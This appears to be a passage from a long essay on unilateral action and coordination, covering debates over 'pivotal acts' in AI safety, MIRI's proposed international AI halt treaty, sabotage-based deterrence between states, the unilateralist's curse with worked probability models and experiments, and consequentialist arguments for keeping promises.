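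People also disagreed about whether to look for decisive acts at all. One critic, commenting on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, compared AI safety to nuclear power plant safety. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, the critic argued, but engineers make plants safe by adding many layers of protection. The critic thought most of the safety of complex systems comes from such measures, and challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the last three billion years.

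The reply was that AGI has no precedent, so the lack of past pivotal acts is weak evidence about whether the world will need one. A rule that heroic acts rarely matter does not help anyone recognize an exception. The post's author added that many vague plans sound somewhat helpful but would not end the danger even if people carried out all of them. This is a fair challenge to Critch and Christiano. Christiano hopes safe AI systems will speed up alignment research, demonstrate the dangers to doubters, and use up the easy opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow quickly. None of these is pivotal, and he thinks none has to be. But he would still need some reason to expect that together they will keep the risk low for as long as unsafe AI remains possible.

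Yudkowsky's defender made two more points. The first was about the word "safer". When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Likewise, a company that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself but may make a disaster caused by someone else more likely, and a consequentialist has to count both effects. The second was that people should be able to discuss such acts without disgrace. Even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that one will be necessary should want humanity to have thought about it in advance. One of the critics put the chance that such planned acts would be the solution at about 2% to 5%, which is still enough to justify discussing them. It doesn't justify a company in adopting the plan, and Critch objects mainly to companies that do.

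Some participants also denied that a pivotal act must be unilateral. An international moratorium that held until researchers had solved alignment would be pivotal in Arbital's sense, and governments would have carried it out together. An opponent answered that the acts Yudkowsky had in mind would surprise almost everyone who currently has influence over the world, and couldn't imagine governments agreeing to one. Both sides can be right, because the participants were discussing everything the definition allows, while their opponent was discussing the acts people were actually proposing.

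### MIRI's turn to an international halt

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) announced that it would prioritize an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It said that until recently it had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to solve the problem of many actors building AGI, because an international agreement was so obviously difficult. It changed its priority because it had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected.

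The second reason is close to what Critch had predicted. New capabilities impressed outsiders, and some of them began to consider restrictions. The original argument depends on an unstated premise that nobody else would do the stopping, and MIRI had become less sure of it. But MIRI still wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed, though less unlikely than any other plan it knew of. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) also asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development if they later decide to.

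Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, brought the case for a halt to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they argue that countries that understood the danger would want to join a treaty for their own survival. They accept that a leader might gamble on a technology with a 95% chance of bringing great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think building superintelligence now would be suicide. For countries that disagree, they want monitoring, enforcement and, as a last resort, military force.

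Members of MIRI's technical governance team have drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition led by both countries that would eventually cover the world.

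The coalition would ban the use of more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train an AI model. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require its approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times the upper limit. To make cheating difficult, members would track AI chips and keep all large collections of them in monitored facilities.

They would also restrict research. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would not need approval. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2022, arguing that joint restraint would only buy time unless both hardware and software stopped improving.

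The coalition would first use diplomacy, export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and could then disrupt their AI projects. Abecassis describes it as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Yudkowsky had asked Critch who would monitor the world's computers and what would happen to countries that refused. Yudkowsky's colleagues answered both questions in their treaty, which is close to a pivotal process but makes the coercion explicit.

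The draft agreement is much less unilateral than a pivotal act by a company. At least two rival governments must be convinced before anything happens, and countries that sign accept the restrictions, though some may do so under pressure. But the coalition would also impose the halt on countries that refuse. Whether this counts as unilateral depends on whether the coalition has the right to decide for everyone, and a shared belief in the danger doesn't settle that. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and the draft limits the number of countries needed to change the agreement, to allow a quick response.

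Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers. They reply that the current course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They also conceded in 2025 that there was not yet the political will for the treaty, and suggested building up to the treaty in stages.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

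Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain one another without such a treaty. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that supplied data for training AI. They argue that if one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter each state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed, and they think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

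Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence would be easy to see from space and would invite attack. If they are right, other states would also have reason to disable a company's planned pivotal act before the project finished, and the company would face this problem before any of those Critch raises.

They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the same capabilities that are meant to trigger a pause, and because without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. The second objection is weaker against MIRI's treaty, which relies on inspection and the threat of force, but the first applies to the treaty too.

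Deterrence replaces one company's power over everyone with several states' power over one another. Yet each state would still decide alone when to carry out its threat, without the agreement of the state it attacked or of other states that thought the project harmless. A project would be safe only if every state able to disable it held back, so the most alarmed of them would decide for the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend measures to reduce the danger, such as making data centres more transparent, communicating clearly how each side would escalate, and building AI facilities far from cities.

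*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, suggests that a similar arrangement may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. The threat of sabotage alone might then deter countries from provocative projects. But countries might also carry out increasingly severe sabotage, up to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips.

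## Why well-meaning actors who decide separately act too often

When any one of several states can sabotage an AI project or cool the planet on its own, the government with the most extreme estimate of the benefits of acting decides for everyone, and extreme estimates are more likely than others to be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model to show that this unilateralist's curse can affect even careful, unbiased actors who are devoted to the common good.

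### How the danger grows with the number of actors

Suppose N actors can each undertake an initiative whose true value to the world is V. Nobody knows V. Each actor's estimate equals V plus an independent random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V is negative, an actor holds back unless its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, so it holds back with probability F(−V). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V)^N. Therefore:

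> Chance that at least one acts = 1 − F(−V)^N

Now suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and V = −1. An actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, so the chance that it holds back is F(1), or 0.841.

> One actor: 1 − 0.841 = 16%
>
> Four actors: 1 − 0.841⁴ = 50%
>
> Five actors: 1 − 0.841⁵ = 58%
>
> Twenty actors: 1 − 0.841²⁰ = 97%

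Each of twenty states would judge such a project correctly 84% of the time, yet at least one would almost certainly go ahead. If the project were twice as harmful (V = −2), the chance of at least one going ahead would still be 37%. This chance approaches 100% as the number of actors grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the project is so harmful that even the largest error couldn't make it look worthwhile.

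Five actors rarely miss a good project. If V = +1, all five would have to be too pessimistic at once, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Although each actor is as likely to guess too low as too high, almost all of the group's mistakes are acting when no one should.

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. When many bidders estimate what an object is worth, the one with the highest estimate usually wins and probably pays too much. The expected overpayment grows with the number of bidders. Unlike an overpaying bidder, who loses their own money, a state that misjudges the aerosols changes the climate for everyone.

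The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided each member is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent. This is consistent with the finding that actors who decide separately act too often. When V = −1, a majority of the twenty states would wrongly favour the project less than once in 10,000 times. Together, the governments have nearly all the information they need, but they waste it by letting the highest estimate determine whether the project goes ahead.

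The curse doesn't require errors that follow a bell curve, or even that one actor can act alone. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten organizations that campaign on behalf of AI systems that might have morally significant mental states. Any one of them can start a political fight over the issue, and each has a 90% chance of judging correctly whether this would help. If it would do harm, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If critics inside and outside each organization cut its error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance rises to 74%. Without such criticism, if it takes at least two organizations to start the fight, the chance that two or more make the mistake is still 26%.

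### Reasoning as if everyone else had declined

An actor who can't consult anyone can still correct for the curse. Experienced bidders do this by offering less than they think an object is worth, because they consider what it is probably worth if theirs is the highest bid. Likewise, the twentieth state's decision matters only if the other nineteen hold back, since otherwise somebody releases the aerosols anyway. So that state should work out how good the release is likely to be if its own estimate is higher than everyone else's.

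How much this lowers the estimate depends on what such initiatives are usually like. Suppose their true values also follow a standard normal distribution, so that half of them are harmful. A single actor with an estimate of x should then expect a true value of x/2, because half the variation in its estimates is error, and it should act whenever x is above zero. When there are several actors, each should act only if its estimate exceeds some threshold T. At exactly T, an actor should be indifferent, which means that the expected value of V is zero given that its own estimate is T and all the others are below T:

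> ∫ V × φ(V) × φ(T − V) × Φ(T − V)^(N−1) dV = 0

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under it up to that point. The three factors after V stand for how common initiatives of that value are, how likely such an initiative is to produce an estimate of T, and how likely the other N − 1 estimates are to fall below T.

The threshold for acting is 0 for one actor, 0.54 for two, about 1 for four and about 1.8 for twenty. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) reaches the figures for two and four actors by an equivalent method, searching for the threshold that maximizes the group's expected payoff. With two actors, an estimate of 0.54 would normally imply a true value of 0.27, but learning that the other actor's estimate was lower reduces this to zero.

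If four actors use the threshold, at least one of them will undertake a project worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% when they trust their own estimates. But all four will hold back from a project worth +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happens without the threshold.

This calculation requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are and to expect them to use the same threshold. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum essay that applies earlier work on juries, explains why the second condition matters. Suppose five scientists can each publish a dangerous discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist has a hunch that is right 75% of the time. If everyone publishes whenever their hunch is favourable, a scientist with a favourable hunch knows that her choice changes the outcome only when the other four have unfavourable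 ones. In that case the chance that publication is good is 1 in 28, so she should stay silent.

But the other scientists can reason the same way. If they all stay silent whatever they think, their silence is no longer evidence, and she should trust her own hunch again. So neither always publishing on a favourable hunch nor never publishing is stable. In the stable solution, a scientist with a favourable hunch publishes with a certain probability, chosen so that the others' silence is just informative enough to leave her indifferent between publishing and staying silent.

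For fifteen scientists, the essay's method has each one release the discovery with a probability of about 15% when their hunch favours release. A harmful discovery then gets out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their hunches, and a beneficial one stays secret 18% of the time. Adding more scientists hardly changes either error rate. Rational actors still do much worse than a majority vote among the same fifteen people, which would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

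### Whether people make the correction

Economists have some grounds to doubt that people reason this way. Eyster and Rabin's *Cursed Equilibrium* builds a theory on evidence that people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. Bidders who make this mistake can predict how often others will drop out of an auction but fail to see that they dropped out because they had learned something.

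In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. They gave hypothetical scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and ran games for money with members of the public. In one game, a group must open one of two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. Each member has a private clue of known reliability. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B, so a member who chooses B on a weak clue may override others with strong clues pointing to A. Baldava's *Unilateralist* reproduces this game as a computer simulation.

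Participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back from options that looked desirable. On balance, they usually acted too readily, though fear of responsibility reduced this tendency when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This is mildly reassuring about a decision that three or four governments can make, but much less so about a technology that hundreds of laboratories can use.

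There is similar evidence from organizations. Draper Fisher Jurvetson, a venture capital firm, worried that it was rejecting promising companies, so it let a single partner's vote approve an investment. The partners then became much less inclined to vote yes. Piezunka and Schilke, in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, found the same pattern in an experiment in which participants played partners at such a firm. When an investment needed fewer votes, each participant was less willing to vote for it, which partly cancelled the effect of the looser rule.

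People can sometimes learn to make the correction. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites research on federal auctions in which firms bid very rationally. But those firms could bid many times and notice when they had overpaid, while a government that alters the climate may get only one try.

### Three ways to conform

The principle of conformity tells actors to correct for the curse but doesn't specify a method, and Bostrom and colleagues describe three.

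The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides, which can remove the disagreement altogether. But sharing takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous, as with the recipe for an airborne virus. People can also still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

Another method is for each actor to adjust its beliefs, as in the threshold calculation. In theory this could also end disagreement, because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same prior probabilities cannot disagree if each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. But real people start from different assumptions, can't do the calculations reliably, and seldom have a single number for a project's value. Bostrom and colleagues therefore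 think the full method will typically be infeasible. An actor can still use a rough version by demanding stronger evidence than usual before acting alone.

The remaining method is to defer in action while continuing to disagree. For example, a rule that only the tallest person able to undertake the initiative may decide whether to do so would work. Height has nothing to do with good judgment, but the decision would depend on one estimate instead of the highest of many. Nobody would accept this rule, and it provides no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment. A majority vote is more practical and also cancels out many individual mistakes.

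Bostrom and colleagues compared the expected payoffs of these rules for five actors. Their assumptions imply the following figures for a project worth −1, a project worth +1, and the average over all projects:

| Rule | Project worth −1 | Project worth +1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | −0.58 | +1.00 | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | −0.16 | +0.84 | 0.28 |
| Each acts only above the threshold (about 1.1) | −0.08 | +0.95 | 0.33 |
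| Majority vote | −0.03 | +0.97 | 0.35 |
| All estimates pooled | −0.01 | +0.99 | 0.36 |
| Everyone knows the true value | 0 | +1.00 | 0.40 |

When five well-meaning people each act on their own judgment, the results are worse on average than if one of them, chosen by an arbitrary trait such as height, decided for the group. Using the threshold recovers much of the loss without any communication. Voting does better still, and nearly as well as pooling all the evidence, even though each voter reveals only a yes or a no.

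When no vote is possible, an actor can imagine how one would go. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so an imagined vote won't prevent all the excess action, but it should restrain those who know they are unusually optimistic. Where laws or customs already prevent unilateral action, actors can follow them. This often fails between countries because there may be no relevant international law. If every scientist defers to their own government, the most enthusiastic government will decide for the world.

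A group can also bargain. In an example from *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, one organization wants to start a movement for AI rights, another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would ruin its own. If both prefer patient technical work to running both campaigns at once, each can drop its plan in return for the other doing the same, even if both still think they were right.

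### Who should vote

In the calculations above, everyone able to undertake the initiative gets a vote. This group is usually easy to identify, but it may be strange to put it in charge. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a project that three actors could carry out and that two of them favour. A vote among the three would approve it, even though almost all of the millions of people who would have to live with it are opposed.

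If the vote is only meant to estimate V accurately, outsiders with useful and reasonably independent judgment should vote, whether or not the project affects them. If it is meant to respect the people affected, those people should vote even if they know little about the project. Bostrom and colleagues mention both purposes, but the mathematics supports only the first, because it treats votes only as evidence about V.

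Sometimes outsiders can't be given the evidence they would need to decide. The researchers who made HIV airborne, for example, can't tell a wider electorate exactly what they would be publishing without publishing it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the researchers could imagine a world where everyone already has the information, and consider whether people there would vote to release it in the actual world. This may be better than ignoring outsiders, but the researchers would have to guess how people who disagree with them would vote, and the most enthusiastic researcher might well overestimate support for release.

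### When mistakes or values are shared

So far we have assumed that the actors' errors are independent. In practice, governments read the same scientific papers, and their advisers may have studied at the same universities. Suppose half the variation in each actor's error comes from a source they all share, such as a flawed climate model. For a project worth −1, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead then falls from 58% to 41% with five actors, and from 97% to 65% with twenty. If their errors were identical, the chance would be 16% for any number of actors.

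Shared error weakens both the unilateralist's curse and its remedies. If half the variation in the actors' errors is shared, a majority vote among five actors wrongly approves the project 11% of the time, compared with 3% when their errors are independent. Other actors' refusals are also weaker evidence that a lone actor is wrong, so it should raise its threshold for acting by less. For two actors, that threshold drops from 0.54 to about 0.39.

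Agreement can be misleading for the same reason. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who receive new private evidence in each period and can see what the others did earlier. Once one person has chosen the wrong action, the others are more likely to choose it too, so the whole group may agree on a mistake.

A commenter on the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives a starker example, in which 90% of a population takes its opinions from one guru and the other 10% follow many different teachers who all think the guru is wrong. The minority may have the better evidence, but counting everyone's opinion equally would count the guru's opinion once for every follower. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", forming their own views but using the combined result for important decisions. Deference in action allows this because people can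 still disagree.

The assumption of shared values matters even more. In the model, an actor who goes ahead when V is negative has made a mistake by its own standards. But suppose the twentieth state wants a cooler planet to improve its own harvests and doesn't mind much if rain fails elsewhere. It may have estimated every effect correctly. In that case, the other nineteen states' refusals aren't evidence that it has misjudged its own interests, so they give it no reason to lower its estimate. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that the remedies for the curse don't reliably work for this more general problem of actors harming others.

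Conformity may do harm when the group's aims are bad. In 2013, Bostrom and colleagues considered a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could destroy by pulling out. If each boss defers to the others, the cartel survives, and everyone else would be better off if the bosses found it harder to cooperate. The mafia is an extreme case, but companies and governments can also serve mainly themselves while believing that they serve the common good. An actor should therefore give more weight to an objection from someone with the same aims and different evidence than to one from a competitor who would gain if the actor held back.

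### The dissenters the principle would have silenced

The main objection to the principle of conformity is that much of what people now call progress began with individuals whose contemporaries wanted them to stop. Bostrom and colleagues admitted in 2013 that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would presumably have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among colleagues who had access to the papers.

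They reply that people may remember the dissenters who were right and forget a larger number who were wrong. In Ellsberg's case, a vote that included the public might have gone the other way. Past dissent may also have succeeded by luck, just as an irrational bet on a roll of the dice can win. Even thousands of scientific gambles were in effect a single bet if they all depended on whether science as a whole turned out well.

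The appeal to luck is hard to test, because it could explain away any good record. Their other reply is more convincing. In the past, fear of authority may have held people back so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If so, the mathematics is correct, but removing the curse alone would have made things worse. This reply concedes that the principle improves decisions only where the tendency to act too readily is stronger than the pressure to conform, and we can't use the model to identify those cases.

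Bostrom and colleagues think that modern science may be such a place, since it rewards originality and people admire independent thinkers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disagrees that the pressure has gone. It lists loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost funding and missed promotions, along with the sheer difficulty of finding better ways to do anything. On this view, a general principle of conformity would just slow progress further, and people who want to stop a project should describe the specific harm it would do. The essay allows for caution about weapons technology, but maintains that the harms there are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor. (The magazine that published the workings of the hydrogen bomb in 1979 did so on public-spirited grounds.)

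Several of the essay's heroes don't fit the model. Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, were opposed by people with very different values, so their success doesn't justify ignoring well-meaning colleagues. Commenters also objected that a good record with older inventions is a poor guide to technologies with global and irreversible effects. Others replied that every generation has thought its own inventions were uniquely dangerous. That is true, but an irreversible mistake does more harm than one that people can correct.

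*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that people may already conform by about the right amount instinctively, in which case deliberately trying to conform would make them conform too much. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues are evidence against this, since participants still acted too often overall. But nobody in those games risked losing a career, and the result may differ for an employee considering defying an employer.

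### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions have already dealt with most cases. Suppose a researcher searching for malaria drugs by computer finds a promising molecule that might have side effects. Many others are running similar searches, so the researcher may well be the most optimistic. The researcher should still send the molecule for testing, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs also pursue ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of the ideas probably are, but society gains from the attempts.

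He is also not very worried about a single city releasing aerosols over the world's objections. He thinks countries now settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations, which make them share information even if they don't know about the curse. Bostrom and colleagues are less confident about international institutions. His argument also works better for drugs than for aerosols, because a regulator can stop a drug, while stopping aerosols would mean stopping a state.

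Armstrong makes three exceptions. Institutions learn from experience, so they are badly prepared for very rare disasters. When critics questioned experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on ordinary internal reviews and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge, neither of which was designed to deal with a small chance of catastrophe. Institutions also fail where regulation is weak, as it was when companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. And new technologies often arrive before anyone has written rules for them. A large technology company can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it, so Armstrong thinks it should take more care than a small one. He says all three exceptions apply to future AI.

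These exceptions make the principle easier to defend. In practice, it applies when nobody could catch a mistake afterwards. A chemist with a promising molecule can rely on the next stage of testing to catch any error, but someone about to release a self-spreading organism may be the last person able to stop it.

### The same mistake in reverse

Requiring everyone's consent would prevent the twentieth state from acting alone, but it would also let any single state block a good project. Suppose a climate treaty is worth +1 and fails unless all five parties join. If each party has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one refuses is 58%. That is the same as the chance that at least one of five actors undertakes a project worth −1.

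The correction also reverses, because a party's refusal makes a difference only if all the others want to join, and their willingness is evidence that the treaty is good. With two parties, each should therefore join unless its own estimate of the treaty's value is below −0.54, and with four, unless it is below about −1. A government that finds a treaty slightly harmful should sometimes ratify it anyway. The principle of conformity therefore differs from a rule of doing nothing when in doubt, which would make the excess of refusals worse.

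Experiments on committees suggest that the details of a veto matter. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) found that committees took longer to decide when one member had a veto. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe) compared a rule that requires everyone to vote yes with a majority rule under which members may also use a veto. Under the majority rule, a member with mild doubts can vote no without blocking everyone else, and keep the veto for serious objections. This rule did better, though its success seemed to depend on how the experimenters presented the veto to participants.

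A group can also look bolder or more timid than its members when any one of them can approve a risky choice, or when all must agree. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a formal study of decisions in companies, compares these two extremes and shows that the same people can have markedly different attitudes to risk as a group, depending on the rule.

Between these extremes, a group can choose which mistake it would rather make. If three of the five actors must agree, they approve a project worth −1 about 3% of the time and reject one worth +1 equally often. If four must agree, the chance of approving the bad project falls to about 0.3%, but they reject the good one 18% of the time. Requiring four votes might be reasonable when a mistaken release is permanent and a rejected project can be voted on again next year, but it would be a poor choice if the planet were warming fast and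 this year's vote were the last useful chance to act.

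## Why a consequentialist might keep promises and act as part of a group

A majority vote restrains an overconfident state only if the losing side abides by the result. Suppose the twenty states in the aerosol example sign a pact to follow the majority. The vote goes against release, but one state still estimates the expected value of release at +40. Act consequentialism gives promises no weight apart from their consequences, so the state seems free to break its promise. However, a pact does little good if its members will leave whenever their own calculations favour it, and a consequentialist has to count the loss of the pact's benefits too.

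### Choosing as if everyone will know

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who opposes pivotal acts, writes in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016) that he compares the consequences of his options and picks the one he likes best. When he imagines choosing an option, however, he pretends that choosing it makes everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it.

A consequentialist who is tempted to repeat a friend's secret might consider what would have happened if the friend had known he would repeat it. The friend would probably not have told him, and that loss is usually larger than anything he could gain by talking. This reasoning is strange because the friend has already told him, so he has to decide as if he didn't yet know whether the friend would confide in him. *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (Christiano, 2013) proposes a theory of this kind, which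 recommends whatever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it.

We can treat the pact the same way. Suppose it has already prevented releases that would have done 60 units of harm, breaking it would cause 15 units of future harm through lost trust, and the other states would never have signed if they had known a signatory would break it.

> Counting only the release: +40
>
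> Counting the trust lost afterwards: 40 − 15 = +25
>
> Counting what the others would have done had they known: 40 − 60 = −20

A naive consequentialist considers only the first line and a more careful one considers the first two, but Christiano considers all three and keeps the promise.

The third line needs some defence, since the pact exists and the 60 is safe. Christiano argues that people's expectations of him come from past dealings with him, dealings with similar people, his reputation, reasoning about what he is likely to do, and attempts to read his character. Each of these gives him a reason to be trustworthy. If he betrays someone, people will think worse of him and of others like him. Those others also tend to decide as he does, so his choice is linked to theirs. And anyone who can predict him accurately will trust him only if he is trustworthy. Since these sources account for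 everything people expect of him, he thinks that pretending his choice controls their expectations leads to roughly the right decision.

Some of these reasons depend on updateless decision theory, a disputed theory of rational choice that Christiano uses. Under this theory, a person follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before learning what situation they were in. Under causal decision theory, an act's value depends only on what the act causes, and a betrayal today can't cause a friend to have been more guarded last year. Someone who rejects updateless decision theory still has to count the damage to reputation and to other people's trust, but may end up at the second line.

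A critic of the essay replied that an ideal utilitarian would do whatever had the best results, including the effects on trust. Christiano answered with a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she believes he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. If she can tell that he would then refuse to pay, she leaves him in the desert. The critic was not persuaded, because consequentialism is about what actually happens when people act, and real people may be poor judges of one another. Both points seem right. The hitchhiker's problem is serious to the extent that people can tell whether others will keep their word, and governments can often do this fairly well using spies, defectors and leaked documents.

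### Why this is not a ban on breaking one's word

Christiano doesn't always keep his word. He tries to do what he has said he will do, but a promise counts as one cost or benefit among others. If someone asks a question he doesn't want to answer, and refusing would itself give the answer away, he will probably lie. (A commenter suggested refusing some harmless questions as well, so that a refusal reveals nothing.)

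He thinks a rule that one's word is inviolable asks too much, because the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. It also asks too little, because an ally bound only by the literal content of promises is just slightly more useful than one with no scruples. He wants to be someone others will predictably be glad to have dealt with, a standard that also applies in many cases where nobody promised anything. The twentieth state in the original story had signed no pact, but it would still have to consider how its neighbours would behave if they knew it altered the climate whenever its own estimate was favourable.

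About six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the rule but had changed his mind about its justification. He no longer thought that consequences were the only or most important way to judge such principles, and he suspected that some of his earlier attempts to derive ordinary moral norms from consequences had involved motivated reasoning. He had also become more reluctant to retaliate against people who wronged him, which he had originally been willing to do even when it brought no direct benefit.

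### Betrayals that rarely come to light

An obvious way to escape the cost of lost trust is to betray people only when they are unlikely to notice. Christiano argues that this saves much less than it appears to. Suppose Bob can cheat Alice in a situation where she has a 50% chance of catching him, or in one where she has a 5% chance. If being caught in the second situation costs him ten times as much, the expected cost is the same:

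> 0.5 × c = 0.05 × 10c

He gives three reasons to expect a difference of about this size. To deter cheating that she seldom detects, Alice has to punish it more severely when she does detect it. She also has only a tenth as many observations of how people behave when they will probably get away with it, so each one changes her opinion more. And people tend to think that how someone acts when they don't expect to be caught reveals their real character.

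Christiano concludes that the expected loss from cheating stays high as the chance of detection falls, and drops steeply only when detection is almost impossible. But Alice's response has a limit. If the worst she can do is refuse ever to deal with Bob again, and he would lose 20c as a result, a 1% chance of detection gives him an expected loss of only 0.2c, compared with 0.5c in the original case. A commenter also doubted that people adjust their anger to the odds of discovery, which they rarely know. The argument is therefore more convincing for betrayals that are hard to detect than for those that are almost impossible to detect.

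### Considerateness inside a community

Christiano is mainly concerned with one person's conduct. In *Considering Considerateness*, Schubert and Cotton-Barratt (2017) ask how the members of a group should behave when they are all trying to do good. They write about effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. They use "considerate" to mean guided by how others would like to be treated, which includes being honest, friendly and reliable.

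The direct benefit of a friendly remark is a few minutes of better mood, which is trivial compared with the benefit of a large donation, so a busy altruist might reasonably save the effort. A charity might also raise more money by sharing only the favourable evidence about its work, but donors who discover this will trust it less, and may trust other charities less too. Other fundraisers may copy the charity. Where trust is low, people have to spend money on locks and alarms, and they avoid agreements that they can't easily check.

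Schubert and Cotton-Barratt argue that these indirect effects are larger in a close community doing important work. A member who behaves badly gets a reputation that is hard to escape, makes it harder for colleagues to work together, and may make outsiders suspicious of the whole group. They tentatively conclude that effective altruists should be much more honest and collaborative than ordinary morality requires, for example by clearly stating the best arguments against their own views.

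They accept that considerateness has drawbacks. People who are always helpful attract frivolous requests, and drawing attention to a neglected problem may require pestering someone. It can also make sense to be unfriendly to a person who behaves badly. But they don't think bad behavior is a good reason to stop being honest with that person, because everyone else relies on the same honesty. A government could follow this advice if it stopped cooperating with a state that breaks a treaty but still told the truth about its own compliance.

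The charity that hides bad results is being a naive consequentialist, because it ignores effects that are harder to see. The EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* notes that the term is also used for the view that a consequentialist should always be motivated to do whatever consequentialism requires. A sophisticated consequentialist in this second sense adopts whichever motives will in fact lead to the right acts, and may keep promises out of loyalty without calculating the consequences.

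### Whether people distrust consequentialists

All of this assumes that people trust someone less if they know that person would break a rule for the greater good. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained that if he takes a consequentialist position, other people can't fully trust him, because under some circumstances he might decide to break the rule when dealing with them.

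In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) asked American participants recruited online to read about a runaway trolley that would kill five workers unless someone pushed a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. The participants then saw two other people's answers. One person said they would push the stranger because it is better to save five lives than one, and the other said they would refuse because killing is just wrong. In the first study, 195 participants rated the person who refused as more moral and more trustworthy, by more than one standard deviation on each measure.

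Other participants played a trust game, in which each received some money and chose how much to send to the person whose answer they had read. The experimenters multiplied that amount, and the recipient could return some or keep it all, so sending more was a sign of trust.

| Version | Participants | Sent to the person who refused | Sent to the person who would sacrifice one | Difference in standard deviations |
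|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Push, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor instead of a push, imaginary money | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |

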